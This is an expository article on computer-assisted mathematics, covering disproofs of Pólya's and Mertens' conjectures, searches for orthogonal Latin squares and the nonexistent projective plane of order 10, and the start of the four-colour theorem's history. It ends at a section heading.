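Some conjectures first fail at numbers too large for a search of this kind to have reached in the 1950s. One is a conjecture Pólya made in 1919 about how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so that 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, five have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even number (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10). Pólya suggested that, for every x ≥ 2, the numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. If L(x) is the first count minus the second, the conjecture is that L(x) is never positive for x ≥ 2.

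Pólya checked his conjecture up to about 1,500 by hand. Hansraj Gupta reached 20,000 in 1940, Derrick Lehmer reached 600,000, and in 1955 Sherman Lehman and W. G. Spohn reached 802,000 on the ORDVAC computer at a US Army proving ground. Number theorists cared about the conjecture because Pólya had shown that it would imply the Riemann hypothesis.

In 1942 Albert Ingham reversed that connection, showing how the zeros of the zeta function might be used to refute the conjecture. He considered the graph of L(x)/√x against u, the natural logarithm of x. If the Riemann hypothesis holds and no zero is repeated, this graph is a constant plus an infinite series of waves, one for each zero, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. A zero at height γ on the critical line gives a wave of frequency γ. The constant is about −0.685, which is why the evens are usually behind. They lead only where enough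 waves peak together to outweigh the constant.

Infinitely many waves are hard to control, so Ingham cut the series off at a height T and scaled down the waves near the cut. The result is a finite sum,

S(u) = −0.685 + Σ a(γ) · (1 − γ/T) · cos(γu + φ(γ)),

where γ runs over the heights of the zeros below T, and the sizes a(γ) and phases φ(γ) come from the zeta function. This sum is a weighted average of L(x)/√x over nearby values of u, with no negative weights. An average cannot be larger than everything that goes into it, so if S(u) is positive, L(x) must be positive somewhere. A finite sum of waves also returns, again and again, to nearly any value it has once taken. A single u with S(u) > 0 therefore proves that L(x) is positive for infinitely many x.

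The argument assumes the Riemann hypothesis and that no zero is repeated, neither of which anyone had proved. That did no damage, because Pólya's conjecture implies both. If either assumption were false, the conjecture would be false as well. (Half of the precaution is now unnecessary, since the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the event covered in International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026).)

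Brian Haselgrove, a former student of Ingham's, found a suitable u in 1958. With T = 1,000, which covers the first 649 zeros, he got S(831.847) ≈ 0.00495. The same paper disproved a related conjecture of Pál Turán's by the same method. Haselgrove did not exhibit a counterexample, although MacTutor's biography *Colin Brian Haselgrove* describes the result as one. His u corresponds to an x of 362 digits, far too large to check by counting prime factors, and the method gives no upper limit for the first x at which the conjecture fails.

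To accept this disproof, a reader has to trust Ingham's theorem, which has an ordinary written proof, and also the computed zeros, the sizes and phases of the waves, and their sum. The waves had to contribute 0.685 to cancel the constant and contributed about 0.690, so an error of less than 1% in their total could have made a failed attempt look like a disproof. Haselgrove did the calculation on EDSAC at Cambridge and repeated it on Manchester University's Mark I before he published.

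### From a 362-digit number to 906,180,359

Lehman, who worked at Berkeley and should not be confused with Lehmer, recomputed the zeros and waves on an IBM 701. His paper *On Liouville's Function* reports 0.0050 at Haselgrove's point, in agreement with Haselgrove, and 0.0782 at u = 814.492, which is large enough that the disproof no longer depended on the third decimal place.

Lehman also wanted a specific x. Factoring every number up to a billion would have taken at least 1,000 hours on the faster IBM 704, so he needed a way to compute L(x) at one large x without going through all the smaller numbers. He started from the fact that L(x), L(x/2), L(x/3) and so on, down to L(1), add up to the square root of x, rounded down. For x = 4, the terms are L(4) = 0, L(2) = 0, L(4/3) = 1 and L(1) = 1, which add up to 2. He rearranged this identity to compute L(x) for x near 900 million from tables that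 only went up to a million, which took about 16 minutes per value.

He used the waves to decide where to look. He computed sums with zeros up to heights of 100 and 200 for every u from 12.5 to 20.69 in steps of 0.01, and found a promising peak near u = 20.62, which corresponds to x of about 905 million. The sum was still negative there, but it rose strongly as he included more zeros. He then computed L(x) for one value of x at a time. L(905,000,000) was −1,902 and L(906,000,000) was −584. On the seventh trial he found L(906,400,000) = 708. He then factored every number in two short stretches nearby, and the first x in them with a positive value was 906,180,359, where L(x) = 1.

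Lehman noted that he had not proved 906,180,359 to be the smallest counterexample to Pólya's conjecture. In 1980, Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, only 30,102 lower. The ORDVAC search of 1955 had checked less than 0.1% of the numbers up to that point.

Lehman's counterexample is an explicit number, but it is harder to check than Lander and Parkin's. Nobody can confirm by hand that L(906,180,359) = 1, because that requires finding the parity of the number of prime factors of 906 million numbers. A reader still has to trust a program, but anyone can write another one. The program does only elementary arithmetic and does not rely on the zeta function or any theorem of Ingham's. Lehman used the waves only as a heuristic, so an error there would have wasted machine time without affecting the result.

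### The Mertens conjecture

The Mertens conjecture is that a similar total M(x), in which numbers with a repeated prime factor count as 0, stays between −√x and √x. It too would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Thomas Stieltjes wrote to Charles Hermite in 1885 that he could prove M(x)/√x stays between two fixed limits, probably −1 and 1, but he never published a proof. Franz Mertens published a 50-page table of M(x) for x up to 10,000 in 1897 and called the inequality "very probable".

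Robert Daublebsky von Sterneck extended the table to 5 million and proposed a stronger bound than Mertens had, that |M(x)| is at most half of √x for every x above 200. As with Pólya's conjecture, the disproof came before a counterexample. Wolfgang Jurkat disproved the claim in 1960 with very little computation, and a few years later Gerhard Neubauer found counterexamples near 7.77 billion. The smallest x above 200 at which M(x) exceeds half of √x is 7,725,038,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and half the square root is about 43,946.1.

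By then most experts no longer believed the original conjecture either, although it held for all of the billions of values that had been computed. Ingham had shown that it would imply infinitely many exact relations between the heights of the zeta zeros, in which whole-number multiples of several heights add up to zero. Nobody could think of a reason why even one such relation should exist. The experts were right to give this argument more weight than the computed values.

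Odlyzko and te Riele used Ingham's method in *Disproof of the Mertens conjecture*. Their sum of waves has no negative constant to overcome, but it has to exceed 1 or fall below −1, and the waves are small. Even if the largest waves from the first 400 zeros all crest at exactly the same point, 54 of them are needed to pass 1. They tried to align 70, whose sum could reach 1.0787 at most. If the phases behave like random numbers and each wave has to be within a tenth of its possible range of phases, the expected number of points to try before all 70 waves meet this condition is about 10⁷⁰. Te Riele had earlier used several hundred hours of computer time on an older method of choosing points and had reached only 0.860.

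Odlyzko and te Riele got around this with an algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had published in 1982. It works on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions, and looks for grid points close to the origin. Odlyzko and te Riele built a 72-dimensional grid in which a suitable point close to the origin corresponds to a value of u at which all 70 waves are near their crests. The algorithm wasn't guaranteed to find such a point, but it did. At one 65-digit value of u, the smoothed sum over the first 2,000 zeros came to 1.0615, and at another it came to −1.0097. M(x) therefore exceeds √x for infinitely many x and falls below −√x for infinitely many others.

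Computing the zeros to more than 100 digits took about 40 hours on a CDC Cyber 750 in Amsterdam, and the lattice work took about 10 hours on a Cray-1 at Bell Laboratories. The zeros had to be that precise because the program multiplies each height by u, a 65-digit number, before taking the cosine, so an error in the 66th decimal place of a height would shift the wave noticeably.

A reader need not trust the lattice algorithm. Given the value of u, a separate program can evaluate the finite sum of cosines at that point without repeating the search, so u serves as a certificate. The reader does have to trust Ingham's theorem, the values of the 2,000 zeros, and the claim that these zeros are simple, lie on the critical line and include every zero up to that height. Computers had checked this claim long before 1985, so the disproof relies partly on an earlier verification up to a finite bound.

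More than forty years later, nobody has found an x that violates the conjecture. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ and found that |M(x)| never exceeds 0.571√x for 33 ≤ x ≤ 10¹⁶. Hurst also used the indirect method to prove that M(x)/√x goes above 1.826 and below −1.837 infinitely often. The conjecture therefore fails by a wide margin, yet Johnston and Trudgian (2025), in *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums*, note that every computed M(x) obeys it and refer to the "current futility" of trying to locate the first exception.

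The best available substitute for an explicit counterexample is an upper limit on where the first one lies. János Pintz proved in 1987 that if a slightly different sum of waves exceeds 1 at a suitable u, the first counterexample lies below e raised to the power u + √u, so finding a smaller suitable u lowers the limit. In *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, Kim and Nguyen (2025) used newer lattice methods, developed largely for cryptography, which list many nearby grid points instead of returning one. In barely half a day on a single processor core, they lowered the exponent in the limit from the previous best of 1.017 × 10²⁹ to 1.96 × 10¹⁹.

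A number of that size has about 8.5 billion billion digits. Lehman could follow the waves down to an x for which his formula was practical, but nobody has done the same for the Mertens conjecture. The fastest method that Odlyzko and te Riele considered takes a number of steps proportional to about x^(3/5). They suspected that there is no counterexample below 10²⁰, or perhaps even 10³⁰.

### Mistakes in the hand calculations

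Machine calculations also exposed errors in the tables that had supported these conjectures. Lehman corrects three of von Sterneck's values, giving M(444,444) = −37, M(1,000,000) = 212 and M(4,000,000) = 192. None of the corrected values comes close to violating the Mertens conjecture.

The history of Turán's conjecture has more such errors. Turán gave each number n a weight of 1/n, positive if n has an even number of prime factors and negative if it has an odd number, so the sum begins 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + 1/6. In 1948 he showed that the Riemann hypothesis would follow if T(n), the sum of the weights up to n, stays positive for all large n. Five Danish mathematicians had checked that T(n) is positive up to n = 1,000. In 1952 Larsen corrected their values for 293 and 1,000 and extended the check to 4,528.

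Larsen's own calculation contained at least two errors, according to Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff in *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function*. The final value, T(4528), was wrong and should be about 0.00355. Larsen also mistakenly reported a minimum at n = 2,837, and considered it a near miss because the value was smaller than 1/2,837, about the size of a single further term. T(n) is in fact smaller than 1/n at n = 3, 8, 13 and 32, but then not again until shortly before it first turns negative.

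Such mistakes can survive for decades because the wrong value usually supports the conjecture as well as the correct one does. Someone checking only whether T(n) was positive would not have noticed the error. But a false counterexample prompts an immediate check, as Hayes's misprint did.

Haselgrove had proved in 1958 that T(n) is negative infinitely often, again without finding a case. Borwein and colleagues found the first one, n = 72,185,376,951,205, by adding up the series from the beginning on a cluster of computers over 30 nights, which used about two and a half years of processor time. At that n the sum is only about −0.00000000000001, so they kept it accurate to at least 44 decimal places. They also totalled the positive and negative terms separately and checked that, with the minus signs removed, the two totals added up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which they could compute by another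 method. The sum turns positive again at the next number and changes sign more than 327,000 times before 75 trillion.

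## Searching for combinatorial designs and proving that none exists

A combinatorial design is an arrangement of finitely many objects in which certain combinations occur equally often. Statisticians use designs to plan experiments, for example to lay out ten fertilisers on a field so that each appears once in every row and column of plots. For any given size there are finitely many arrangements, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle whether a design exists. However, a search that finds nothing proves that no design exists only if the program is correct.

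Euler's problem of the 36 officers asks for two orthogonal Latin squares of side six, so it is a question about designs. Here is an orthogonal pair of side three, with both squares written into the same cells.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | BB | CC |
| BC | CA | AB |
| CB | AC | BA |

The first letters form one Latin square and the second letters form another. The two squares are orthogonal because all nine possible pairs of letters occur. Three or more squares are mutually orthogonal if every two of them are orthogonal.

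### The end of Euler's conjecture

Euler conjectured that no orthogonal pair exists for any side that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, but Tarry had confirmed this only for side 6. If q is the smallest of the prime powers in the side's factorization, at least q − 1 mutually orthogonal squares always exist. Harris MacNeish later made the broader conjecture that there are never more than q − 1. For side 10 = 2 × 5, the maximum would then be one square, so there would be no orthogonal pair, as Euler had conjectured.

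Ernest Parker, a mathematician at the Univac division of Remington Rand, disproved MacNeish's conjecture with a method that gives four squares of side 21 = 3 × 7, where the rule gives two. Euler's own conjecture still stood, and Parker considered his result an "unimportant near miss", according to a *New York Times* report of 26 April 1959 reprinted in *The Euler Spoilers*. Raj Chandra Bose and Sharadchandra Shrikhande, at the University of North Carolina, thought it more important. Bose saw how to fill large blocks of cells at once, and Shrikhande used the idea to build a pair of side 50 within ten minutes. They then found a pair of side 22. Parker studied their proof and, thirteen days later, had a pair of side 10. In a joint paper submitted that August, the three proved that Euler was wrong about every side in his list except 6.

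Computer searches had already failed to find a pair of orthogonal Latin squares of side ten. In 1957 Lowell Paige and Charles Tompkins programmed SWAC to look for one and stopped it after ten hours without a result, according to *Latin squares and a story of computer science history*. Parker told the *Times* that a large research computer, which he did not name, had spent more than 100 hours on a single case without reaching a conclusion. He estimated that the best machine available would need at least a century to refute Euler's conjecture for side ten.

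### How Parker found the squares of side ten

Some later accounts nevertheless say that a computer found Parker's pair. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026), for instance, attributes the pairs of side 10 and side 14 to computer search. The confusion is understandable because Parker worked for a computer manufacturer and did write programs for this problem.

Parker found his orthogonal pair of Latin squares of side 10 by algebra, without a machine search. *Further Results on the Construction of Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares*, by Bose, Shrikhande and Parker, credits him with a general theorem that gives an orthogonal pair of side (3q − 1)/2 whenever q is a prime power that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Taking q = 7 gives side 10. Bose, Shrikhande and Parker obtained side 14 by the same technique, the method of differences. Parker's computer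 search was separate work, and Ostrowski and Van Duren (1961), in *On a theorem of Mann on Latin squares*, cite it separately from his paper on orthogonal squares.

The method needs so little calculation that a reader can carry it out. One version for side ten uses the numbers 0 to 6 and the letters A, B and C as the ten symbols and also as the row and column labels. Four entries give each cell's row, column, symbol in the first square and symbol in the second. The construction starts from twelve cells.

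| Letter | Starting cells |
|---|---|
| A | 0 1 6 A, 1 0 A 6, 6 A 0 1, A 6 1 0 |
| B | 0 2 5 B, 2 0 B 5, 5 B 0 2, B 5 2 0 |
| C | 0 3 4 C, 3 0 C 4, 4 C 0 3, C 4 3 0 |

The next step adds 1 to every number, with 6 going back to 0, and leaves the letters alone. Repeating it until the numbers return to where they started gives 12 × 7 = 84 cells. Seven more cells have the same number in all four places, from 0 0 0 0 to 6 6 6 6. The last nine of the 100 cells, where the row and the column are both letters, hold the pair of side three shown earlier.

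We can check that no cell is filled twice by looking at the first two entries, the row and the column. In the six starting cells where both are numbers, the column minus the row is 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 and 4, with 0 again following 6. Each difference occurs once, so the shifts produce every pair of different numbers exactly once. Each letter also occurs once as a row and once as a column, each time with a number, and the shifts pair it with all seven numbers. The same is true of any other two of the four entries, which is all an orthogonal pair requires.

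Computers became useful for the problem soon afterwards. A later program by Parker, on a UNIVAC 1206, took nearly an hour to find a solution. A search for a partner to a given square goes much faster if the program first lists the square's transversals, which are sets of ten cells with one in each row, one in each column and no symbol repeated. The cells where the partner has a particular symbol form a transversal of the given square, so the program only has to look for ten transversals that do not overlap, instead of guessing a hundred symbols one at a time.

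### A matrix of side 92 and a pair of functions

A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Its side must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that every multiple of 4 is possible. In 1961 the smallest undecided case was 92. Leonard Baumert, Solomon Golomb and Marshall Hall found a matrix of that size with an IBM 7090 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and published it in 1962.

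John Williamson had shown how to assemble a 92 × 92 Hadamard matrix from four 23 × 23 matrices, so the search did not have to cover all 92 × 92 arrays of signs. The first row of each small matrix determines the rest and has only 11 free signs, which leaves 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion. Most of these can be ruled out because the squares of the four first-row totals must add up to 92. Each total is odd, and the only sets of four odd squares that add up to 92 are 81 + 9 + 1 + 1 and 49 + 25 + 9 + 9.

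Anyone can confirm the result by comparing the 4,186 pairs of rows. If the search had found nothing, it would have shown only that no four matrices of side 23 fit Williamson's construction, and a Hadamard matrix of side 92 might still have existed. Đoković later found that the construction fails for matrices of side 35, so it cannot produce a Hadamard matrix of side 140.

Finite searches also helped with a question about continuous functions. Suppose that f and g each map the numbers from 0 to 1 into themselves without jumps, and that they commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. For example, x² and x³ commute because both orders give x⁶. Each such function leaves at least one number fixed. In the 1950s several mathematicians asked whether two such functions that commute must share a fixed number, as x² and x³ do.

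The question has infinitely many cases, but part of it is finite. Let h be the result of applying f and then g. If h leaves x fixed, it also leaves f(x) fixed, because h(f(x)) = f(h(x)) = f(x). So f shuffles the fixed numbers of h among themselves, and f and g have a common fixed number exactly when this shuffle leaves at least one of them in place. Glen Baxter had worked out which shuffles are compatible with continuity. William Boyce used a computer to list these shuffles and narrow down the candidates, then constructed two commuting functions with no common fixed number. He presented the result in his 1967 thesis and published it in 1969. John Philip Huneke independently found a counterexample at about the same time. Boyce used the program only to guide his search, and his proof that the functions work does not rely on it.

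### From orthogonal squares to projective planes

In all these cases the object exists. The best-known search for a design that does not exist concerns projective planes. A finite projective plane consists of finitely many points and lines such that any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. (A further condition excludes trivial cases, such as all the points lying on one line.) It has order n if every line contains n + 1 points, in which case it has n² + n + 1 points and as many lines. If the seven points of the plane of order 2 are numbered 1 to 7, its lines are 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356.

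Bose showed in 1938 that a plane of order n is equivalent to a set of n − 1 mutually orthogonal Latin squares of side n. To construct the plane from the squares, Bose's method treats the n² cells as points and each row and column as a line. For each square, the cells that contain a given symbol also form a line. A row and a column meet in one cell, and lines from two different squares meet in one cell because the squares are orthogonal. Two rows do not meet, so the construction adds a point that lies on all the rows, another that lies on all the columns, and one for each square that lies on all of that square's lines. A final line joins the added points. For n = 10, this would take nine mutually orthogonal squares and give 111 points and 111 lines.

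Small projective planes also helped mathematicians construct Latin squares. Bose, Shrikhande and Parker started from the seven-point plane in a second proof that a pair of orthogonal Latin squares of order ten exists.

Projective planes exist for every order that is a power of a prime, and nobody has found one of any other order. Order 6 is impossible, since it would need five mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 6 and not even two exist. In 1949 Richard Bruck and Herbert Ryser proved that if n leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 4, a plane of order n can exist only if n is a sum of two squares. This excludes 6 again, but it doesn't exclude 10, which is 1 + 9.

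Order 10 was therefore the smallest undecided case. In *The Search for a Finite Projective Plane of Order 10* (1991), Clement Lam recalls that when he was a graduate student, Ryser advised him to leave the problem alone because it was too difficult. Lam followed the advice until 1980, when he took it up with colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal.

### The code of a plane that may not exist

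A direct search would have to fill a 111 × 111 table with a 1 wherever a line contains a point and a 0 elsewhere. Nobody could do this without knowing more about the table, and mathematicians learned more from the theory of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to repair damaged messages.

Each line in a plane of order 10 would be a set of 11 points. The sum of two sets is the set of points that belong to exactly one of them. In the seven-point plane, for example, the sum of the lines 123 and 145 is 2345. The code of a plane is the collection of all sets that can be made by adding lines. These sets are called words, and the weight of a word is the number of points in it. The code of a plane of order 10 would have 2⁵⁶ words, including the 111 lines, which have weight 11.

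Any line shares one point with every other line and 11 points with itself, both odd numbers. Each of these words would therefore meet every line in an even number of points if it is a sum of an even number of lines, and in an odd number otherwise.

A word of weight 12, for example, meets every line in an even number of points. Eleven lines pass through each of its points, and each of these lines must contain at least one of the word's other 11 points. So each contains exactly one, and no three of the 12 points lie on a line. A searcher can start from these 12 points and check whether the rest of the plane can be built around them.

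A plane might not contain such a word, but its code would have to contain some words of low weight. Apart from the empty set and the lines, the lightest possible words have weights 12, 15, 16, 19 and 20. Jessie MacWilliams had found equations that relate the number of words of each weight in a code to the numbers in a second code derived from it. With one extra position added, the code of a plane of order 10 would be identical to its derived code, so the equations would relate its own numbers to one another. The numbers of words of weights 12, 15 and 16 would then determine all the others. If those three numbers are zero, the plane must have exactly 24,675 words of weight 19. Proving that no words of weights 12, 15, 16 and 19 exist would therefore rule out the plane.

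MacWilliams, Neil Sloane and John Thompson excluded weight 15 in 1973 with a computer search. John Carter ruled out some of the weight 16 cases in a 1974 thesis. Lam, Larry Thiel, Stanley Swiercz and Brendan McKay excluded weight 12 in 1983, and Lam, Thiel and Swiercz ruled out the rest of weight 16 in 1986. That left weight 19, which was by far the hardest.

### The search for words of weight 19

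A word of weight 19 meets every line in an odd number of points. If it met a line in seven points, adding that line to the word would remove the seven shared points and bring in the line's other four, giving a word of weight 12 + 4 = 16. If it met a line in nine points, the sum would have weight 10 + 2 = 12. The earlier searches had excluded both weights. Eleven shared points would give a word of weight 8, which the code cannot contain. Every line must therefore meet the word in one, three or five points.

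Three counts determine the number of lines of each kind. There are 111 lines in total. Each of the 19 points lies on 11 lines, giving 209 incidences, and each of the 171 pairs of points lies on exactly one line. There must therefore be 6 lines with five points of the word, 37 with three and 68 with one.

Lam's group tried to build the plane up from these lines, starting with the six that each contain five points of the word. Up to relabelling, these six lines can meet the 19 points in 66 ways, and the group eliminated 21 of them by various arguments. For each of the other 45, a program listed every way of placing the 37 lines with three points, which gave 639,624 starting configurations in total. The group then had to try to extend each one to the other 92 points of the plane.

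The group needed about 27 months on a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer, and about three months on a CRAY-1A, a supercomputer that Nick Patterson ran for them at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton. The CRAY finished in November 1988 without finding a plane of order 10. It then emerged that its program had been unable to handle a few subcases. A small modification fixed all but one, and the group ran the last with another program of their own. By 29 November they had again concluded that none exists.

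### Hardware faults and programming errors

Lam did not claim that the computation had run without errors. The worst kind of fault was a random change to a bit in memory, which could make the program skip a branch of the search undetected. The CRAY-1A reportedly suffered such a fault about once every thousand hours. The group had not recorded the running time and estimated it at 3,000 hours, though Patterson later thought it was closer to 2,000. Lam therefore expected two or three undetected faults. Patterson found one by chance when he reran some configurations after a hardware problem and the statistics for one of them changed.

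Lam argued that such faults were very unlikely to have hidden a plane. A plane of order 10 would contain 24,675 words of weight 19. Other mathematicians had already shown that it would have no symmetries, so no two of these words would be interchangeable. The search could reach the plane by starting from any of them, so it would miss the plane only if two or three random faults blocked every one of these routes.

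The real margin was smaller than 24,675 because the program could abandon a partial plane that also contained a word from a case it had already finished, since the search of that case would have found the plane. This shortcut saved time but removed some of the repetition on which the argument depends. Even so, it is hard to see how a handful of random faults could have blocked all the remaining routes to a plane.

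The argument does not cover programming errors, which are not random. If the routine that extended the configurations wrongly rejected a valid plane, it could do so on all 24,675 routes, and the extra routes would give no protection. A mistake confined to a single case is less dangerous, because the search would miss a plane only if every route to it ran through that case.

When a search finds no plane, its output is hard to check because a faulty program can also find none. Researchers can still compare intermediate results, such as the number of starting configurations, which should be the same in every correct search. Lam's group kept statistics for this purpose.

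### The search repeated with SAT solvers

In 2011 David Roy repeated the search in his master's thesis at Carleton University and also found no plane. Bright, Cheung and colleagues got the same result using SAT solvers in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2021). They translated each step into a formula with one true-or-false variable for each entry of the table. Earlier searches used programs written specially for this problem and left no certificates, but the SAT-based search produced them.

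The SAT solvers confirmed that there are 66 ways to begin. In the 45 remaining cases, they found 639,075 starting configurations, while Lam's group had found 639,624. The totals differ by less than 0.1%, but the counts disagree in eight cases, with larger errors that partly cancel out in the totals.

| Case | Lam's group | Bright and colleagues | Difference in Lam's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 | +338 |
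| 12 | 10,966 | 10,635 | +331 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 | −2,082 |
| 23 | 8,033 | 7,971 | +62 |
| 39 | 1,010 | 505 | +505 |
| 56 | 1,554 | 794 | +760 |
| 58 | 4,329 | 4,188 | +141 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 | +494 |

An overcount does not necessarily undermine the search. In case 39 the older count is exactly double the new one, which suggests that the program counted each configuration twice and only repeated some work. The discrepancy in case 16 is more serious because, if the new count is right, Lam's list lacked at least 2,082 configurations, more than a quarter of the total, and the search would have missed any plane that started from one of them.

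Roy's total differs from both of the others, so at least two of the three totals are wrong. Bright and colleagues could not find out why, because the code and data from the earlier searches no longer exist. Their own count has better evidence behind it, since their certificates show that no configuration is missing. They confirmed this with a second method that did not remove equivalent configurations during the search. It produced 56,157,420 configurations before relabelling and took about 150 times as long.

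None of the discrepancies changed the answer. The solvers found 24,882 partial solutions among the selected columns and showed in about six minutes that none extends to a plane. The main computation took about 15,000 hours of processor time but, run in parallel, finished in about 16 hours. The certificates came to about 110 tebibytes (about 120 terabytes), and checking them took about 33,000 hours, about twice as long as finding them.

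A certificate shows that a formula has no solution. It does not show that the formula describes a projective plane correctly. The formulas came from scripts that nobody had formally verified, and a mistake there could have excluded a genuine plane before any solver started work. The reduction also depended on theorems proved on paper. One was Carter's result that the code of a plane must contain a word of weight 15, a word of weight 16 or a "primitive" word of weight 19, which is one that meets no line in more than five points. (This allowed the new verification to skip weight 12. Bright and various colleagues had already produced certificates for weights 15 and 16.)

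For a complete formal proof, someone would have to use a proof assistant to prove these theorems and to show that the formulas follow from the definition of a plane, then connect the result to the certificates. Bright and colleagues thought this was possible with existing tools but expected it to be a significant challenge, partly because checking so many certificates in a reasonable time requires many machines. Their search still requires much less trust than Lam's did, because nobody has to believe that the solver explored every branch.

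### Three squares of side ten

Because no plane of order 10 exists, there is no set of nine mutually orthogonal squares of side ten. Bruck had proved that any seven such squares could be extended to nine, so there is no set of seven either. Parker found a pair, so the largest possible number is between two and six, as *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) notes. Ten is the smallest side for which the exact number is unknown.

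Nobody knows whether even three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of side ten exist. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* still listed the question as open in September 2026. There are too many squares of side ten to search them all, so mathematicians have looked for triples with additional structure that makes the search smaller.

McKay, Meynert and Myrvold searched for triples containing a square with some symmetry, meaning that its rows, columns and symbols can be rearranged to give the same square back. They found none, so every square in a triple would have no symmetry. Their result rules out the squares that are easiest to search, but most squares of side ten have no symmetry.

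In *Pairs of MOLS of order ten satisfying non-trivial relations*, Gill and Wanless (2022) searched for pairs of orthogonal Latin squares with a structure called a relation. A relation is a choice of some rows, some columns and some symbols from each square such that every cell is covered by an even number of them. Choosing all the rows and all the columns always works, so that relation is called trivial. Gill and Wanless found 18,526,320 essentially different pairs with at least one non-trivial relation, and none of them extends to a triple. A triple could still exist if none of its pairs has a non-trivial relation. The restriction to pairs with such relations is more relevant to sets of four, because Peter Dukes and Leah Howard proved in 2014 that any four mutually orthogonal squares of order ten must satisfy at least two non-trivial relations.

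In 1999 Wendy Myrvold considered orthogonal triples of 10 × 10 Latin squares in which one square contains a smaller Latin square of side four. She showed that two of the squares would have to fit one of 28 patterns, and excluded 20 of these. Bright, Keita and Stevens (2026), in *Myrvold's Results on Orthogonal Triples of 10 × 10 Latin Squares*, confirmed all 20 exclusions with a SAT solver. For each of the other eight patterns, the solver found an orthogonal pair, in less than two hours on a large computing cluster. Myrvold's method excludes a pattern by showing that no orthogonal pair fits it, so excluding these eight will require an argument that also takes the third square into account.

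## How the four-colour theorem was reduced to a finite check

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Francis Guthrie wondered about this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. There are infinitely many maps to check, because a map can have any number of countries, whereas a projective plane of order 10 would have exactly 111 points. Some mathematicians proved the theorem for maps up to a certain size and then raised the limit, as others did with Fermat's last theorem. Philip Franklin reached 25 countries in 1922, and Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple reached 40 in 1968 (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem for maps of every size by reducing it to fewer than two thousand checks, which a computer carried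 out.

### The smallest counterexample

The proof replaces each country with a point, called a vertex, and joins two vertices with an edge if their countries share a border. The result is a planar graph, one that can be drawn without edges crossing. Colouring the map means colouring the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Extra edges can only make this harder, so it is enough to consider triangulations, in which every region, including the one outside, has three sides.

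If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest triangulation that needs a fifth colour, and four colours would be enough for every planar graph with fewer vertices. To show that this counterexample cannot exist, mathematicians look at configurations, which are small pieces of a triangulation in which each vertex has a specified number of neighbours.

- An unavoidable set is a list of configurations such that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them.
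- A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it, because a four-colouring of some smaller graph would lead to a four-colouring of the whole.

If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample, so the theorem is true. The set can be finite even though there are infinitely many triangulations.

### Kempe's colour swaps

Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published the first attempt of this kind in 1879. His unavoidable set comes from Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and regions. In a triangulation each region has three edges and each edge borders two regions, so 3F = 2E, and the formula becomes E = 3V − 6. Each edge has two ends, so the numbers of neighbours add up to 2E = 6V − 12. If each vertex with d neighbours gets the score 6 − d, the scores therefore add up to exactly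 12, however large the triangulation is. At least one score must be positive, so some vertex has three, four or five neighbours. (It cannot have fewer in a triangulation with more than three vertices.)

A vertex with three neighbours is reducible because one can remove it, colour the smaller graph that remains, then put the vertex back and give it a colour that its neighbours do not use.

With four neighbours, this fails only if all four have different colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the vertex. The red neighbour and every vertex that can be reached from it along a path of only red and green vertices form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives both ends of an edge the same colour.

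If the chain does not include the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing vertex. If it does include the green neighbour, the chain and the missing vertex form a closed loop with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No chain of blue and yellow vertices can cross that loop. Swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain therefore frees blue without changing the yellow neighbour's colour.

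Kempe thought that two swaps would free a colour when there are five neighbours. The difficult case is when they are red, blue, red, green and yellow in order, with one chain joining blue to green and another joining blue to yellow. The blue–green chain separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so a red–yellow swap can turn that red neighbour yellow without changing the yellow one. The blue–yellow chain separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so a red–green swap can turn that red neighbour green without changing the green one. Kempe concluded that no neighbour would be red after both swaps.

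Each swap is valid alone, but both are needed to free a colour. The blue–green and blue–yellow chains can cross at a blue vertex, and near the crossing a yellow vertex in one swap can be next to a green vertex in the other. Both vertices then turn red, as Monroe and Nguyen show in *Four Color Problem*. Doing one swap first does not help, because it can break the chain that made the other safe. Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890 and rescued enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

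### Testing larger configurations

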